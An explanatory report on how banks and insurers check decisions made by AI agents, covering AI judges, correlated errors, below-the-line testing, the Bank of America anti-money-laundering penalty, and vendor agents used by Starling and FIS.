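# Checking AI decisions in banks, insurers and compliance teams: layered quality assurance and audit trails

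## How banks and insurers check decisions, and what changes when AI makes them

Banks and insurers make many small decisions about their customers: whether a payment looks like money laundering, whether an applicant gets a loan, whether a policy covers a hospital bill. A wrong decision can leave someone without a home or medical treatment, or let criminal money through, so firms have long had second reviewers, specialist departments and outside examiners check some of these decisions. Software has been involved for decades, mostly by producing scores, such as credit scores, that a person or a fixed rule acts on. More recently, firms have started to use AI agents, which are AI systems that plan steps, use tools or databases, and take action themselves.

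An agent is usually one step in a decision pipeline, the chain of software, AI models and people that takes a case from input to final action. When agents handle most of the cases, people can no longer read every decision. Firms then use other AI systems to check the agents, and those checkers need testing too. Recursive quality assurance means testing each layer of checks in turn until the firm reaches evidence that does not depend on the system under review. The term is descriptive and does not refer to an established standard.

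### One alert, from trigger to closure

In an invented but ordinary case, a café's business account takes in about $30,000 a month, nearly all of it from card sales. In one week, eleven people who have never paid the café before send it a total of $48,000, and the next day $46,000 goes to a company abroad. The bank's monitoring software has a rule to flag money above a set amount that arrives and leaves within two days. These payments trigger the rule, and the software creates an alert, which marks a customer or transaction for investigation of possible financial crime.

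An analyst opens the alert, looks through the account's history and reads the bank's notes on the business from when the café became a customer. Analysts close most alerts at this stage, after finding an innocent explanation and typing a few sentences of reasons. This one is less clear, so the analyst passes it to an investigator, who looks up the foreign company in a public register, searches the news and sanctions lists for the names involved, and asks the café for paperwork. The café may have begun catering weddings, in which case the eleven payers are couples leaving deposits and the $46,000 bought ovens. Or the invoices may be forged and the café may be passing on the proceeds of a fraud. The investigator weighs both explanations and writes a narrative, an account of who paid whom and whether the payments make sense. If the investigator still suspects financial crime, the bank must file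 a suspicious activity report with the authorities. Otherwise the investigator closes the case.

The bank will often never learn whether that decision was right. If the café was laundering money and the investigator closed the file, the closure is a false negative, meaning a case that someone should have flagged, escalated or corrected but nobody did. Overlooked launderers don't complain to the bank the way customers do when it freezes their accounts by mistake.

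False negatives also arise before any analyst is involved. If the eleven payments had added up to slightly less, the rule would not have raised an alert and there would be no file to re-read. Banks look for such cases through below-the-line testing, in which they investigate a sample of cases that fell just under the alert threshold.

As a case moves through each step, the software and staff record the rule that fired, the searches, the paperwork, the narrative and the name of the person who closed the case. These records form the audit trail, which an outsider can use to reconstruct who decided what, and on what information.

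### The checks that existed before AI

The check closest to the decision is approval by a second person. A supervisor reads the investigator's narrative and signs it before the bank files a report or closes a high-risk case. Insurers similarly cap the size of claim that one handler may settle alone. Approval catches careless mistakes and makes it harder for one dishonest employee to suppress a case. It is weaker against omissions, because the supervisor mostly reads the narrative and seldom goes back to the account, and so is unlikely to notice a payer whom the investigator never looked up.

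A separate quality team then re-reads a sample of closed files each month and scores them against a checklist. Sampling detects common errors fairly well but often misses rare ones. If one closure in a thousand is wrong, a random sample of 100 files has only about a 10% chance of including any wrong closures.

Model validation examines the monitoring rule itself, which neither of these checks does. Validators, who are independent of the people who built the model, rerun the rule on past transactions, question the threshold, and may order below-the-line tests. They do this before the bank first uses the model, and again at intervals or after a significant change. The method suits a model that doesn't change between validations and returns a number that people can compare with what later happened.

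Banks divide responsibility for all of this among what they call the three lines of defence: the business unit, the risk and compliance functions, and internal audit. The unit that serves the café has to know its customer and owns the risk. Compliance sets the monitoring policy and challenges how the business applies it. Internal audit examines both and reports to the board, and an auditor may well recheck files that the quality team has already passed. Banks had these layers of checking long before they had AI agents. Government examiners and external auditors also pick files of their own choosing and use the audit trail to follow a case from trigger to closure.

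All of these arrangements depend on people making decisions slowly enough for others to re-read a useful share of them. They also depend on analysts making different mistakes from one another, an assumption that firms rarely write down.

### The same alert with AI agents

Now suppose the bank gives the alert about the café to an AI agent. The agent works out what information it needs, pulls the account history, queries the company register, searches for the eleven names, and drafts a narrative with a recommendation to close or escalate. Some medium and large institutions already use generative AI in money-laundering investigations to combine information from several sources and write the investigative narratives. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported this in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption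 of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

The agent's work may then go to an AI judge, which is a language model that grades the output of another model or agent against written criteria. Here the criteria might be whether the narrative accounts for all eleven payers and whether a document in the file supports each statement. Some members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are also experimenting with AI that oversees other AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

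Human involvement in this pipeline varies. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves each output before anyone uses it, or each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and can intervene but doesn't approve each action. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), adds a level with more human control, where AI only recommends and a person decides, and one with less, where AI runs with no person involved. A firm can also combine these levels. The Financial Stability Board, in its final guidance, tells firms to set triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

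A "human in the loop" can check less than the phrase suggests, depending on what the human approves. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose agent watches for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules. The bank's fraud team reviews and approves every rule before it goes live. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the Board credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year. The bank processes millions of payments a day, and the team approves the rules, not the individual payments they affect. If the team approves a rule that is wrong for some group of customers, the error will be noticed only after the rule is live.

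### How far firms have got with agents

The Cambridge researchers found agentic AI in "active adoption" at 52% of the 352 financial firms they surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026. The sample included 203 fintechs (younger, digital-first firms) and 149 traditional institutions. Their report defines agentic AI as autonomous, multi-step systems that can carry out complex workflows without continuous human intervention. Active adoption covers three stages the report calls piloting, scaling and transforming, so a firm running a single trial counts. Of all the firms surveyed, 29% were piloting and 23% were scaling or transforming. Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement of the results, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), described the same 52% as "experimenting", which seems more accurate.

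Adoption was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions, but nearly all of the gap came from pilots. Past the pilot stage, the figures were 25% and 23%. The firms volunteered and rated themselves, and 37% had fewer than 50 employees, so the sample is no guide to large banks. The report's other 52% figure is the share of firms piloting or using any kind of AI for money-laundering controls and customer identity checks.

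Surveys that use a stricter measure of adoption find lower rates. The consultancy Capgemini surveyed more than 1,000 respondents and found that 10% of banks and insurers run agents at scale and 80% are at the idea or pilot stage, according to Computer Weekly's *Two-thirds of finance firms use suppliers for AI agent development*. The same survey found that 64% of banks use agents for loan processing and 65% of insurers use them for claims, which is consistent with the 10% only if most of that use is still on trial. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which like Capgemini sells to this market, put deployment at about 21% in *From Pilot to Profit*.

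The Boston Consulting Group studied 26 systemically important banks and found that agents made up at most a tenth of AI applications at 88% of them, as Börsianer's *Banken* (2026) reported. American banks seem even more cautious. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026) gives no percentages, but the bankers it covers prefer AI that supports human judgment, such as in document review and compliance testing, to AI that makes decisions autonomously. In Britain, the software supplier SaaScada surveyed 150 banking innovation leaders in March 2026, and 31% were deploying AI of any type in core operations or decisions, according to The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI*.

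The headline figures suggest that between a tenth and a quarter of financial firms run agents in earnest. They do not separate agents that draft a loan refusal from agents that issue it, which is the difference that matters for checking. Control over the agents already in place looks weak, at least among Asia-Pacific banks. Deccan Herald's *AI agents in banking* covered an Accenture survey of these banks, in which 23% governed their agents through a formal lifecycle and access model, while 75% had informal arrangements, limited central tracking or nothing.

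### What AI does to the old checks

Speed is the most visible change. One insurer in the Financial Stability Board's draft receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary underwriting assessment. Staff used to take a day over simple requests and two or three days over complex ones. An AI system now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews the draft. The review is now the slowest step, so managers will be tempted to shorten it. Once investigations become very cheap, a bank can also open many more of them, and a quality team of fixed size then re-reads a smaller share.

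AI tools can make many errors that a hurried reviewer could miss. At a regional bank described in the same draft, a generative AI tool cut the time for a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes and extracted financial data with "over 80%" accuracy, so up to one item in five could be wrong. The Financial Stability Board warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It also says that people commonly but wrongly believe human involvement by itself ensures effective oversight.

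Text is also harder to mark than a score, because two good investigators would write different narratives about the café and both could be right. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), who validate AI applications for financial institutions at the company Prometeia, argue that an answer may be correct but incomplete, or fluent but poorly supported by its sources. An agent can also reach the right answer by a faulty process. Suppose it clears the café, which is in fact innocent, after looking up a different foreign company with the same name. A reviewer who checks only the conclusion will miss the error. Payzun and colleagues therefore want validators to inspect the agent's intermediate steps as well: which tools it called, with what inputs, and what it did when a search failed. Their position paper draws on experience and reports no measurements.

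An AI agent can change after it has been validated, so the validation report may no longer describe the system in use. A conventional scoring model usually stays the same until the bank changes it, but an agent often runs on a supplier's model, which the supplier may update. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms had built internal workflows on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a few companies train. Payzun and colleagues note that a newer model may score better on public tests and still differ in when it refuses a task or how reliably it uses tools. They would retest after any change of model, prompt or tool, using cases the system used to get right, its known failures and high-risk scenarios. The Financial Stability Board adds that some systems are difficult or impossible to return to an earlier version. According to its final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB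 Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), agents' behaviour can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

The last change is probably the most serious. A careless analyst affects only their own files, and a colleague given the same files would have caught some of the mistakes. A faulty agent applies the same fault to every case. If its instructions lead it to accept any matching invoice as an explanation, it will clear every café that submits a convincing forgery. A fault that affects many files is easier to find, even in a small sample, and the bank can correct it everywhere at once, which it can't do with a team of forty people. The greater danger is a fault that appears only in a rare type of case, because the agent gets every such case wrong and the sample hardly ever contains one. The same fault may also affect several firms if they use models from the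 same supplier. OpenAI supplied models to 76% of the firms in the Cambridge survey.

### Checking the checkers, and where it can stop

With these terms in place, the layers are easy to lay out for the café:

- **The decision.** The agent closes the alert.
- **The check.** An AI judge, or a person, reads the closure and passes or fails it.
- **The check of the check.** Testers give the judge files whose right answer they already know, and count how often it gets them wrong.

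The check of the check needs a reference label, the verdict that testers treat as correct when they score a decision or a judge. It usually comes from experts or from a later outcome. Suppose the bank slips 200 bad closures into the judge's queue and the judge passes 30 of them. Its false negative rate on that test is 15%. Suppose also that the agent wrongly closes 4% of the truly suspicious cases. The share of suspicious cases that get past both is

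P(agent misses) × P(judge passes, given that the agent missed).

Using the test result as the second factor gives 0.04 × 0.15, or 0.6%. But the 200 planted files contain mistakes that a tester thought of. The agent's own mistakes come from a language model, and the judge is also a language model, so it may be more likely to miss them. If the judge passes 60% of those mistakes, the true figure is 2.4%, four times as high, and the test would not reveal this. Mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they make the second check less useful than it seems. Payzun and colleagues warn that several judges with the same blind spots can agree on a wrong answer, and they recommend a mix of different judges, with expert review where the judges disagree. Experiments are needed to show how well AI judges do in practice.

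Adding a second judge model to check the first does not establish that the checking is reliable, because the second judge also needs testing, and so does whatever tests it. To end this regress, the chain of checks has to stop at something other than another model's output, and it can do so in three places.

Later outcomes are the best check on a decision where they exist, because a borrower repays or defaults regardless of what a reviewer thought. But they arrive late and only for some cases. A bank can't see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An insurer learns that a denial was wrong mainly when the patient appeals. A compliance team learns that it was wrong to close an alert only if the police or another bank uncovers the crime.

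Expert labels are available sooner. Experienced investigators rework the case and record what they would have done. Their labels count as independent evidence only if they start from the bank's own data, because an investigator who starts from the agent's narrative can miss whatever the agent left out. Experts are expensive, and they disagree on cases like the café. They may also become scarce. The Cambridge report calls it "collective forgetting" when organisations automate a process and then lose the ability to do it by hand. A bank that stops training investigators will eventually have nobody to label its test files.

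The chain of checks can also stop at a third place, an accountable officer who accepts that the evidence is good enough and answers for the result. It stops there because the officer has the authority to end it. This adds no knowledge about the café, but it gives somebody a reason to demand outcomes and labels, and the power to switch the agent off. The Asian Banker reports that the Financial Stability Board's draft leaves accountability with institutions and individuals even where machines do most of the monitoring. When the Cambridge researchers asked who should bear responsibility for harm from AI, 38% of regulators placed it primarily on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of the industry. The most common answer among firms, at 35%, was to settle it case by case. The officer may also have little evidence to rely on. In the SaaScada survey of 150 British banking leaders, 12% were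 very confident that their organisation could explain and justify its AI-driven decisions to a regulator.

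## Bank of America: tests found missed cases and the monitoring stayed as it was

On 13 October 2026, Bank of America admitted that it had wilfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. It had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. For years, the bank's own tests had repeatedly shown that its monitoring software left reportable cases uninvestigated, but managers did not change the software's threshold until December 2023.

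FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, set a penalty of $1.2 billion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set one of $750 million, the largest in its history. FinCEN credits the OCC payment against its own penalty, which leaves $450 million due under FinCEN's order, according to MundoNow's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). A separate $11.6 million settlement over sanctions brings the total to about $1.21 billion. IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures* reports that only Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, and TD Bank have received larger penalties from the Treasury.

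Event Processor, the system at the centre of the case, was conventional automated monitoring and not an AI agent. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) describes fixed rules that the bank's investigators had programmed, and says it is unclear whether the bank used AI specifically. The case is still relevant to AI pipelines, because an agent that closes alerts also leaves a large group of customers whom nobody looks at, and a firm needs much the same kind of test to find out who is in that group. Bank of America had an easier job than a firm with an AI agent would, because its staff could read the rules and see which one was at fault.

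### From a score to a case

Transaction monitoring usually works by adding up warning signs. Each sign carries a risk weight, a number of points for how strongly it suggests crime. The software adds the points that a customer has collected and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, and an investigator sees the customer only if the score reaches the threshold.

*Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), from the American securities regulator, the SEC, describes another stage that Bank of America put between the alert and the analyst. Automated detection and employee referrals produced "events". A system called Event Processor grouped related events, scored each group, and promoted it to a case if it had at least 20 points. Nobody investigated groups that scored below 20. A group could gain points from new events, but an event that had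 not become part of a case within 13 months was "retired" without anyone ever looking at it. The SEC issued the order in June 2026 against Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage, which relied on the same system. Merrill paid $7.5 million and did not admit the findings.

A weight that is too low can keep a customer from being investigated, just as a threshold that is too high can. In the café example, with invented weights, money in and out within two days scores 9 points, the payments from eleven strangers score 6, and the transfer to a company in a country the bank considers high-risk scores 1. The total is 16, so nobody opens the file. If the transfer scored 5, the total would be 20 and an investigator would get the case.

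The bank's internal testing repeatedly showed that Event Processor gave some high-risk factors only one point, according to a law firm's summary of the FinCEN order in Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026). The threshold of 20 also had little basis. FinCEN said it was "initially set by stakeholder judgment".

Crowley and Priamursky point to two more settings. For certain exempt customers, the bank gave zero weight to some cash machine activity and to structuring, which means splitting up cash to stay under reporting limits. Software also released payments automatically when an alert matched criteria that an analyst had earlier cleared as a false alarm. If the analyst had made a mistake, the software could keep releasing payments indefinitely, with no written reason on file. An AI agent that uses past closures as examples could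 repeat an analyst's mistake in the same way.

### How below-the-line testing works

Suppose that a bank opens a case at 20 points, and that 10,000 groups ended last year with between 15 and 19.

1. Testers draw 400 of the 10,000 at random.
2. Investigators work each of the 400 as they would an ordinary case, starting from the bank's own data and preferably without knowing the score.
3. They conclude that 60 of them call for a suspicious activity report. The yield, meaning the share of investigated groups that lead to a report, is 60 ÷ 400, or 15%.
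4. Testers apply the yield to the whole band. Fifteen per cent of 10,000 is 1,500 missed reports, and allowing for the luck of the draw the true number probably lies between 1,150 and 1,850.
5. They compare the result with the cases above the line. If the bank investigated 30,000 of those and filed 6,000 reports, the yield there was 20%.

This bank has missed at least 1,500 of the 7,500 reports it should have filed, or one in five. The true share is probably higher, since nobody has sampled the groups with fewer than 15 points. To find the missing 1,500, the bank would have to investigate the whole band, which would take nearly seven investigations per report, compared with the five it already needs above the line.

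Any threshold will miss some cases, so a test result means little until the bank has decided how many are too many. A false-negative tolerance is a limit, set before the test, on the number or share of missed cases that the bank will accept. Bank of America might have committed to lowering its threshold whenever the yield just below it passed 5%. A result of 15% would then have required a lower threshold. Without a tolerance, managers can call 15% high or low depending on how busy their investigators are.

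A tolerance based on the number of missed reports does not account for how serious they are. More than $1 billion of the $5 billion that Bank of America reported late involved what the Treasury treats as priority risks, such as Chinese money-laundering networks, and a bank might reasonably accept fewer misses for those risks. The count also depends on investigators' judgment. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties After Regulators Identify Serious Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) points out that suspicious activity does not by itself establish a crime, so a false negative in such a test is a missed report, and some of the customers will be innocent.

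A larger weakness of below-the-line testing is that it misses activity the software never scores. Event Processor gave only limited coverage to negotiable instruments, such as cheques and money orders, and tens of billions of dollars in such deposits by high-risk customers went effectively unmonitored. Legal 500 gives the example of two online car-auction businesses that received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. The money orders formed about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million in total. Many were in sequence and added up to just under the $3,000 at which identification rules apply. If deposits like these earn no points, the customers making them never come near the threshold, so a sample from just below it will not include them. To find them, a bank has to go through its products one by one and check which rule covers each.

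### What the tests found, and what managers did

Groups just below Bank of America's threshold had yields of 38% to 45%, according to Legal 500's summary, so investigating ten of those files would have led to about four reports. The SEC found that high yields below the threshold had been visible since at least April 2020, and that some were higher than the yields above it. Lowering the threshold would not fully fix this ranking problem. The weights also needed to change, because the score was ranking customers in those groups in the wrong order.

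The bank recalibrated the weights in 2021, and their net effect fell. Because the threshold stayed at 20, lowering the weights had the same effect as raising the threshold. For example, a group with 22 points would have 18.7 after a 15% cut, so it would fall below the threshold and go unnoticed. The bank's validation reports had repeatedly flagged both the weights and the yields, yet the bank framed the exercise around "case load reduction" and described the resulting loss of reports as "permissible".

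For most of the period, Bank of America had no objective false-negative tolerance, so there was no fixed standard for calling a loss "permissible". The word alone is less damning than it looks, because any tolerance permits some loss. But a bank that recalibrates to shorten its queue tends to accept as much loss as that takes.

In 2023 the bank's then head of financial crimes directed a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps in the controls. The second test's conclusion was that Event Processor was "working as intended". There can be good reasons to repeat a test, such as a badly drawn sample, but repeating only the tests that fail makes a faulty control more likely to pass. If a test has a 10% chance of passing a faulty control, a manager who can run it five times and keep the best result has a 41% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.9⁵). Testers can prevent this by writing down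 what was wrong with the first run before they start the second, and by keeping both results on file. The same rule is useful for AI systems, because a rerun may take only minutes and a small change to the prompt or the test set can shift the score.

The bank also had evidence that did not depend on its software. For several years, more than a third of its investigations began with a subpoena, a police inquiry or another outside prompt. Not all of these were cases the software had missed, since the police sometimes ask about customers whose accounts look ordinary. But such a high share suggests that outsiders were often finding what the software had not. A bank can calculate this share from records it already holds.

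Bank of America lowered the threshold in December 2023 and reviewed the groups it had previously skipped. It found nearly 8,900 reports it should have filed, covering almost $4 billion, an average of about $450,000 each. In Bitcoin We Trust warns in *Bank of America Missed $5 Billion in Suspicious Activity* (2026) against simply adding this total to the $5 billion in the headlines.

### What it would have cost to act

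The bank expected the lower threshold to bring about 16,000 more investigations a month and to require about 750 more staff, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations of financial* (2026). That would have roughly doubled the number of investigations. Each additional employee would have handled about 21 investigations a month, or about one each working day. At an assumed $120,000 per person per year, the additional staff would have cost $90 million a year. This estimate is consistent with FinCEN's conclusion that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs over the period.

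The Treasury said the bank had "prioritized its revenues", in a statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Bank Of America Fined $1.2 Billion For Failing To Report $5 Billion* (2026). Managers had an incentive to leave the threshold alone. Lowering it would have added 750 salaries to the next year's budget. Leaving it alone would have cost nothing that year, because a missed report produces no complaint, and any penalty comes years later and falls on the shareholders. The $1.2 billion fine is probably more than the bank saved by delaying, but a manager in 2021 who thought a penalty unlikely could have judged the delay worthwhile.

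A lower threshold also achieves little if nobody is available to investigate the alerts. Crowley and Priamursky, citing the OCC's October order, report that in 2024, the year after the change, a backlog of 200,000 system-generated alerts had no assigned investigator. From 2019 to 2023, between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity the system captured never reached an investigator.

AI agents that investigate alerts could make 16,000 extra investigations a month much cheaper, which would weaken this incentive but not remove it. People would still have to read whatever the agents or their AI judges escalate. A firm that finds this queue too long can shorten it by relaxing the judge's pass mark, and that change would look as technical as the 2021 recalibration did.

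Revenue also influenced decisions about individual customers. In 2022 compliance staff recommended closing the accounts of one of the car-auction businesses, citing more than 100 money-laundering cases and the bank's inability to work out where the customer's funds came from. The relationship team objected that it was "a large and valued client", and in March 2023 the bank chose a mitigation plan instead. Compliance, the second line of defence, had reached a clear finding but lacked the authority to enforce it. Internal audit, the third line, should have noticed that the bank wasn't acting on such findings, but the OCC judged it ineffective, according to Asianet Newsable's *BofA Fined $1.2B By US Treasury For Violating Anti-Money Laundering Laws*.

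Bank of America's public reply does not explain why it kept the threshold where it was despite yields of around 40%. A spokesperson said that the bank had invested billions of dollars in technology, assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime, and made significant progress on the issues that regulators had raised, according to Proto Thema's *Πρόστιμο μαμούθ $1,2 δισ. στην Bank of America για παραβιάσεις της νομοθεσίας*. The bank also files hundreds of thousands of suspicious activity reports a year, so the 8,900 probably amount to less than 5% of one year's filings. In June, responding to the SEC's order, the bank told Private Banker International that it "continually" reviews and enhances its systems. The reviews took place, but the threshold did not change for more than three years after April 2020.

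### Making a finding binding

The earlier calculation for the café assumed that somebody acts on what the checker finds. There the AI agent wrongly closed 4% of suspicious cases and the AI judge caught 85% of those errors. If staff reopen only a share *a* of the files that the judge fails, the share of suspicious cases that slip through is

0.04 × (1 − 0.85*a*).

The result is the earlier 0.6% when staff reopen all of them, 2.3% when they reopen half, and 4% when they reopen none, the same as without a judge. In that last case, neither a better judge nor a third layer that tests the judge would help. Bank of America was close to this position with its threshold, because its tests showed the problem but the bank left the monitoring as it was for years.

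A firm that ignores its test results can be worse off legally than one that never tests. A broker must report a transaction that it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" is illicit, and the SEC reasoned that Merrill had reason to suspect because its sampling showed that certain groups would lead to reports. A sample doesn't identify which particular customers are suspicious, so the SEC was in effect requiring a firm to look at a class of cases based on what it knew about the class as a whole. The argument seems sound, but it gives a cynical firm a motive not to test at all. Regulators therefore need to require firms both to test and to act on the results.

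The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024), which Bank of America accepted that December without admitting or denying the findings, requires the bank to test its thresholds periodically, have them validated independently, and promptly resolve whatever the validators find. The bank's board must receive a written report of every fault that let potentially suspicious activity escape review, what the bank did about it, and the test that confirmed the fix. The test matters because the 2021 recalibration would have counted as a corrective action if nobody had measured the yields afterwards.

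Some of the order's provisions make it harder to hide an unwelcome result. The outside consultants who assess the monitoring must send their reports, including drafts, directly to the OCC's examiner, so the bank cannot have the wording softened beforehand. If a consultant recommends filing a report on a past case and the bank declines, the case goes on a list with the bank's reasons. The OCC also requires "well-supported risk tolerances", although it lets the bank propose the numbers. A firm that uses AI judges could adopt most of this without an order. It would set the tolerance before the test, send the results to somebody outside the unit that pays for the extra work, and record its reason whenever it decides not to change the system.

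Firms can fail to act even when a written order requires it. More than a year after the 2024 order, the OCC found that Bank of America was still failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity to its investigators. UBS Financial Services, a broker-dealer, agreed under a 2018 order to improve its monitoring of foreign-currency transfers but did not make the changes, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. More than 50,000 transfers worth over $10 billion went unmonitored, and FinCEN fined the company $125 million in 2026, a record for a broker-dealer, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

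## AI agents that investigate money-laundering alerts and the agents that review them

Bank of America expected that lowering the threshold would require about 750 more staff. Suppliers now offer AI agents that could do much of that work in seconds or minutes, and two came into use in autumn 2026. Starling Bank in Britain lets its agent decide alerts. FIS, an American supplier of core banking software, sells an agent that may only recommend decisions, and Amalgamated Bank in New York is deploying it. Neither Starling nor FIS published an error rate at launch.

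### Starling: a decision within 17 seconds

Starling's agent takes an alert from the bank's monitoring software, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers (2026). It runs inside the bank's core system, so it can read account histories and live transactions without waiting for another system to send them.

Starling has not disclosed how much human review the decisions get, how many alerts the agent handles, its false-positive rate, or how long investigations took before the agent was introduced. Without that earlier time to compare with the 17 seconds, nobody outside the bank can calculate the saving. The Paypers reports that the bank owns the model, but it is unclear whether the agent runs on another company's language model, so Starling may own only part of the system.

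Human review is the most important of these gaps. An agent that handled one alert at a time, at 17 seconds each, would finish about 210 an hour. In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, Madhu Nadig, a co-founder of Flagright, which sells similar agents, said an ordinary human investigation takes about five minutes. At that speed, Starling would need 17 or 18 analysts to redo the work of one agent, so its staff presumably review only some of the decisions. If they review only the alerts the agent escalates, they will never see a false negative, because false negatives are all among the alerts it closes.

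Starling's record is a further reason to ask for test results. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, fined the bank £28,959,426 in 2024. Starling had grown from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and its controls had not kept up. Until early 2023 it screened customers against only part of the British sanctions list, and it had no formal method for testing and calibrating its screening systems. These failings came before the agent and concerned a different control, but an agent needs this kind of testing even more.

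### FIS: a recommendation that an analyst must confirm

FIS built its agent with Anthropic, using Claude models, and opened it to all American banks in October. The agent gathers evidence from the bank's systems, compares the alert with what is normal for that customer, and recommends what to do. An analyst must confirm each case before it closes. According to FIS (2026), every statement links to the record, document or cheque image behind it, and the system logs the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's decision. FIS has disclosed much more than Starling about who decides, but not about how often the agent is right.

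Amalgamated's figures are projections, based on comparing its current workflows with what it expects the agent to do. The bank expects the first review of an alert to take over 90% less time, the deeper investigation after escalation about 98% less, and the narrative for a suspicious activity report over 80% less. In November, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* still gave the 98% as a projection. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of AI adoption skeptically, because adoption has no clear definition and there is no good way to measure the return.

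The 98% saving is hard to reconcile with an industry estimate FIS cites in the same announcement, that analysts spend 40 to 60% of investigation time assembling data. An agent that did all of the assembling would save at most 60%. A 98% saving would also require the analyst to do everything else, including the thinking, in a twentieth of the time or less. A five-hour investigation would take six minutes. The estimate comes from a vendor and may not fit Amalgamated, and the agent will also do some of the analysis. Even so, six minutes is enough time to read a summary and confirm it, but not to investigate the customer again.

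It would also be hard to tell whether the analysts were checking anything. According to FIS, 90 to 95% of alerts across the industry are false alarms, so an analyst who approved every recommended closure without reading the file would nearly always seem to be right. A high rate of agreement between analyst and agent is therefore weak evidence of oversight. A more useful measure would be how often analysts overrule the agent when somebody has planted a mistake in the file.

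### How a team of agents works an alert

Many of these systems divide an investigation among several agents. The outsourcing company Genpact sells one with separate agents for customer behaviour, transactions, the customer's profile and earlier alerts, according to The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews*. An analyst must approve any regulated action. The consultancy McKinsey, which advises banks on such systems, describes "squads" of agents that include a checker in McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*. A design that combines these elements would handle the café from the earlier example roughly as follows:

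1. A lead agent reads the alert and the bank's procedure, and divides up the work.
2. One agent pulls the account history and lists the eleven payers and the $46,000 transfer. Another compares the payments with what the café told the bank about its business. Others look for earlier alerts, search the news, and read company documents to find out who owns the foreign company.
3. The lead agent combines the findings into a narrative, links each statement to a record, and recommends closing or escalating the alert.
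4. A quality-assurance agent checks the draft for completeness (does it account for all eleven payers?), sources (does the linked invoice exist, and is it for $46,000?) and policy (does the bank accept this reason for closing an alert?).
5. If the draft fails, it goes back for repair. McKinsey's checking agents can correct minor faults, such as an input in the wrong format, and rerun the step themselves.
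6. A person receives the draft, or receives only the difficult cases, depending on how the bank has set up the pipeline.

Banks differ most in the final step. In its 2025 article, McKinsey recommended keeping manual work for the most complex exceptions and escalations, typically less than 15 to 20% of the total, and checking samples of the agents' other output. It estimated that one person could supervise 20 or more agents. Its newer advice is more cautious. People must assess the agents' findings, deal with gaps in the information and remain responsible for decisions, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, a news agency's account of an October 2026 report. Another recent McKinsey report, covered in Infobae's *Los bancos reducen el trabajo manual con agentes de IA* (2026), recommends that a person authorise every credit decision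 and fraud resolution, and keeps sampling for medium-risk tasks.

The consultancy McKinsey also estimates that banks may need to devote 30 to 50% of an agent network to quality assurance and traceability. In a network of ten agents, three to five would check or document the others' work. The estimate covers only how much checking to build, so a bank still has to find out how many errors the checking catches.

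### What the consultancy has measured

McKinsey's results so far are more modest than its earlier forecasts. The 2025 article put the possible productivity gain from agents at 200 to 2,000%. In McKinsey's projects since then, mainly at European banks in 2025 and 2026, productivity has roughly doubled, a gain of about 100%, with quality as good or better, according to CafeF's *McKinsey* (2026). For transaction monitoring, McKinsey says it has seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40%, far less than the cuts Amalgamated predicts.

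The main finding on quality is that AI agents' reports were more complete than analysts' reports when scored against predefined checklists. This is believable, because agents rarely leave sections out. But a checklist can miss errors. For example, if it gives a point for discussing the foreign company, an agent that looked up a different company with the same name would still earn that point.

Some banks also test consistency, meaning how often an agent gives the same answer when it gets the same input again. This takes little effort because it needs no reference labels. One bank ran ten evaluations of its customer onboarding and required at least 80% accuracy and 70% consistency, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. Across published evaluations, consistency ranged from 72 to 100%. Even the lowest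 result, in which about one run in four gave a different answer, would have met the bank's minimum for consistency. When answers conflict, at least some must be wrong, but consistent answers are only weak evidence of accuracy, because an agent could accept the same forged invoice every time.

The agents did better when data could confirm the answer than when the task called for judgment. CafeF lists three weak spots: judging whether a customer's behaviour makes sense, whether the customer's stated wealth is consistent with other information, and whether a negative news story is about the right person. These judgments decide the café's case. A checking agent is likely to be weak at them too, and more reliable at confirming that an invoice number exists.

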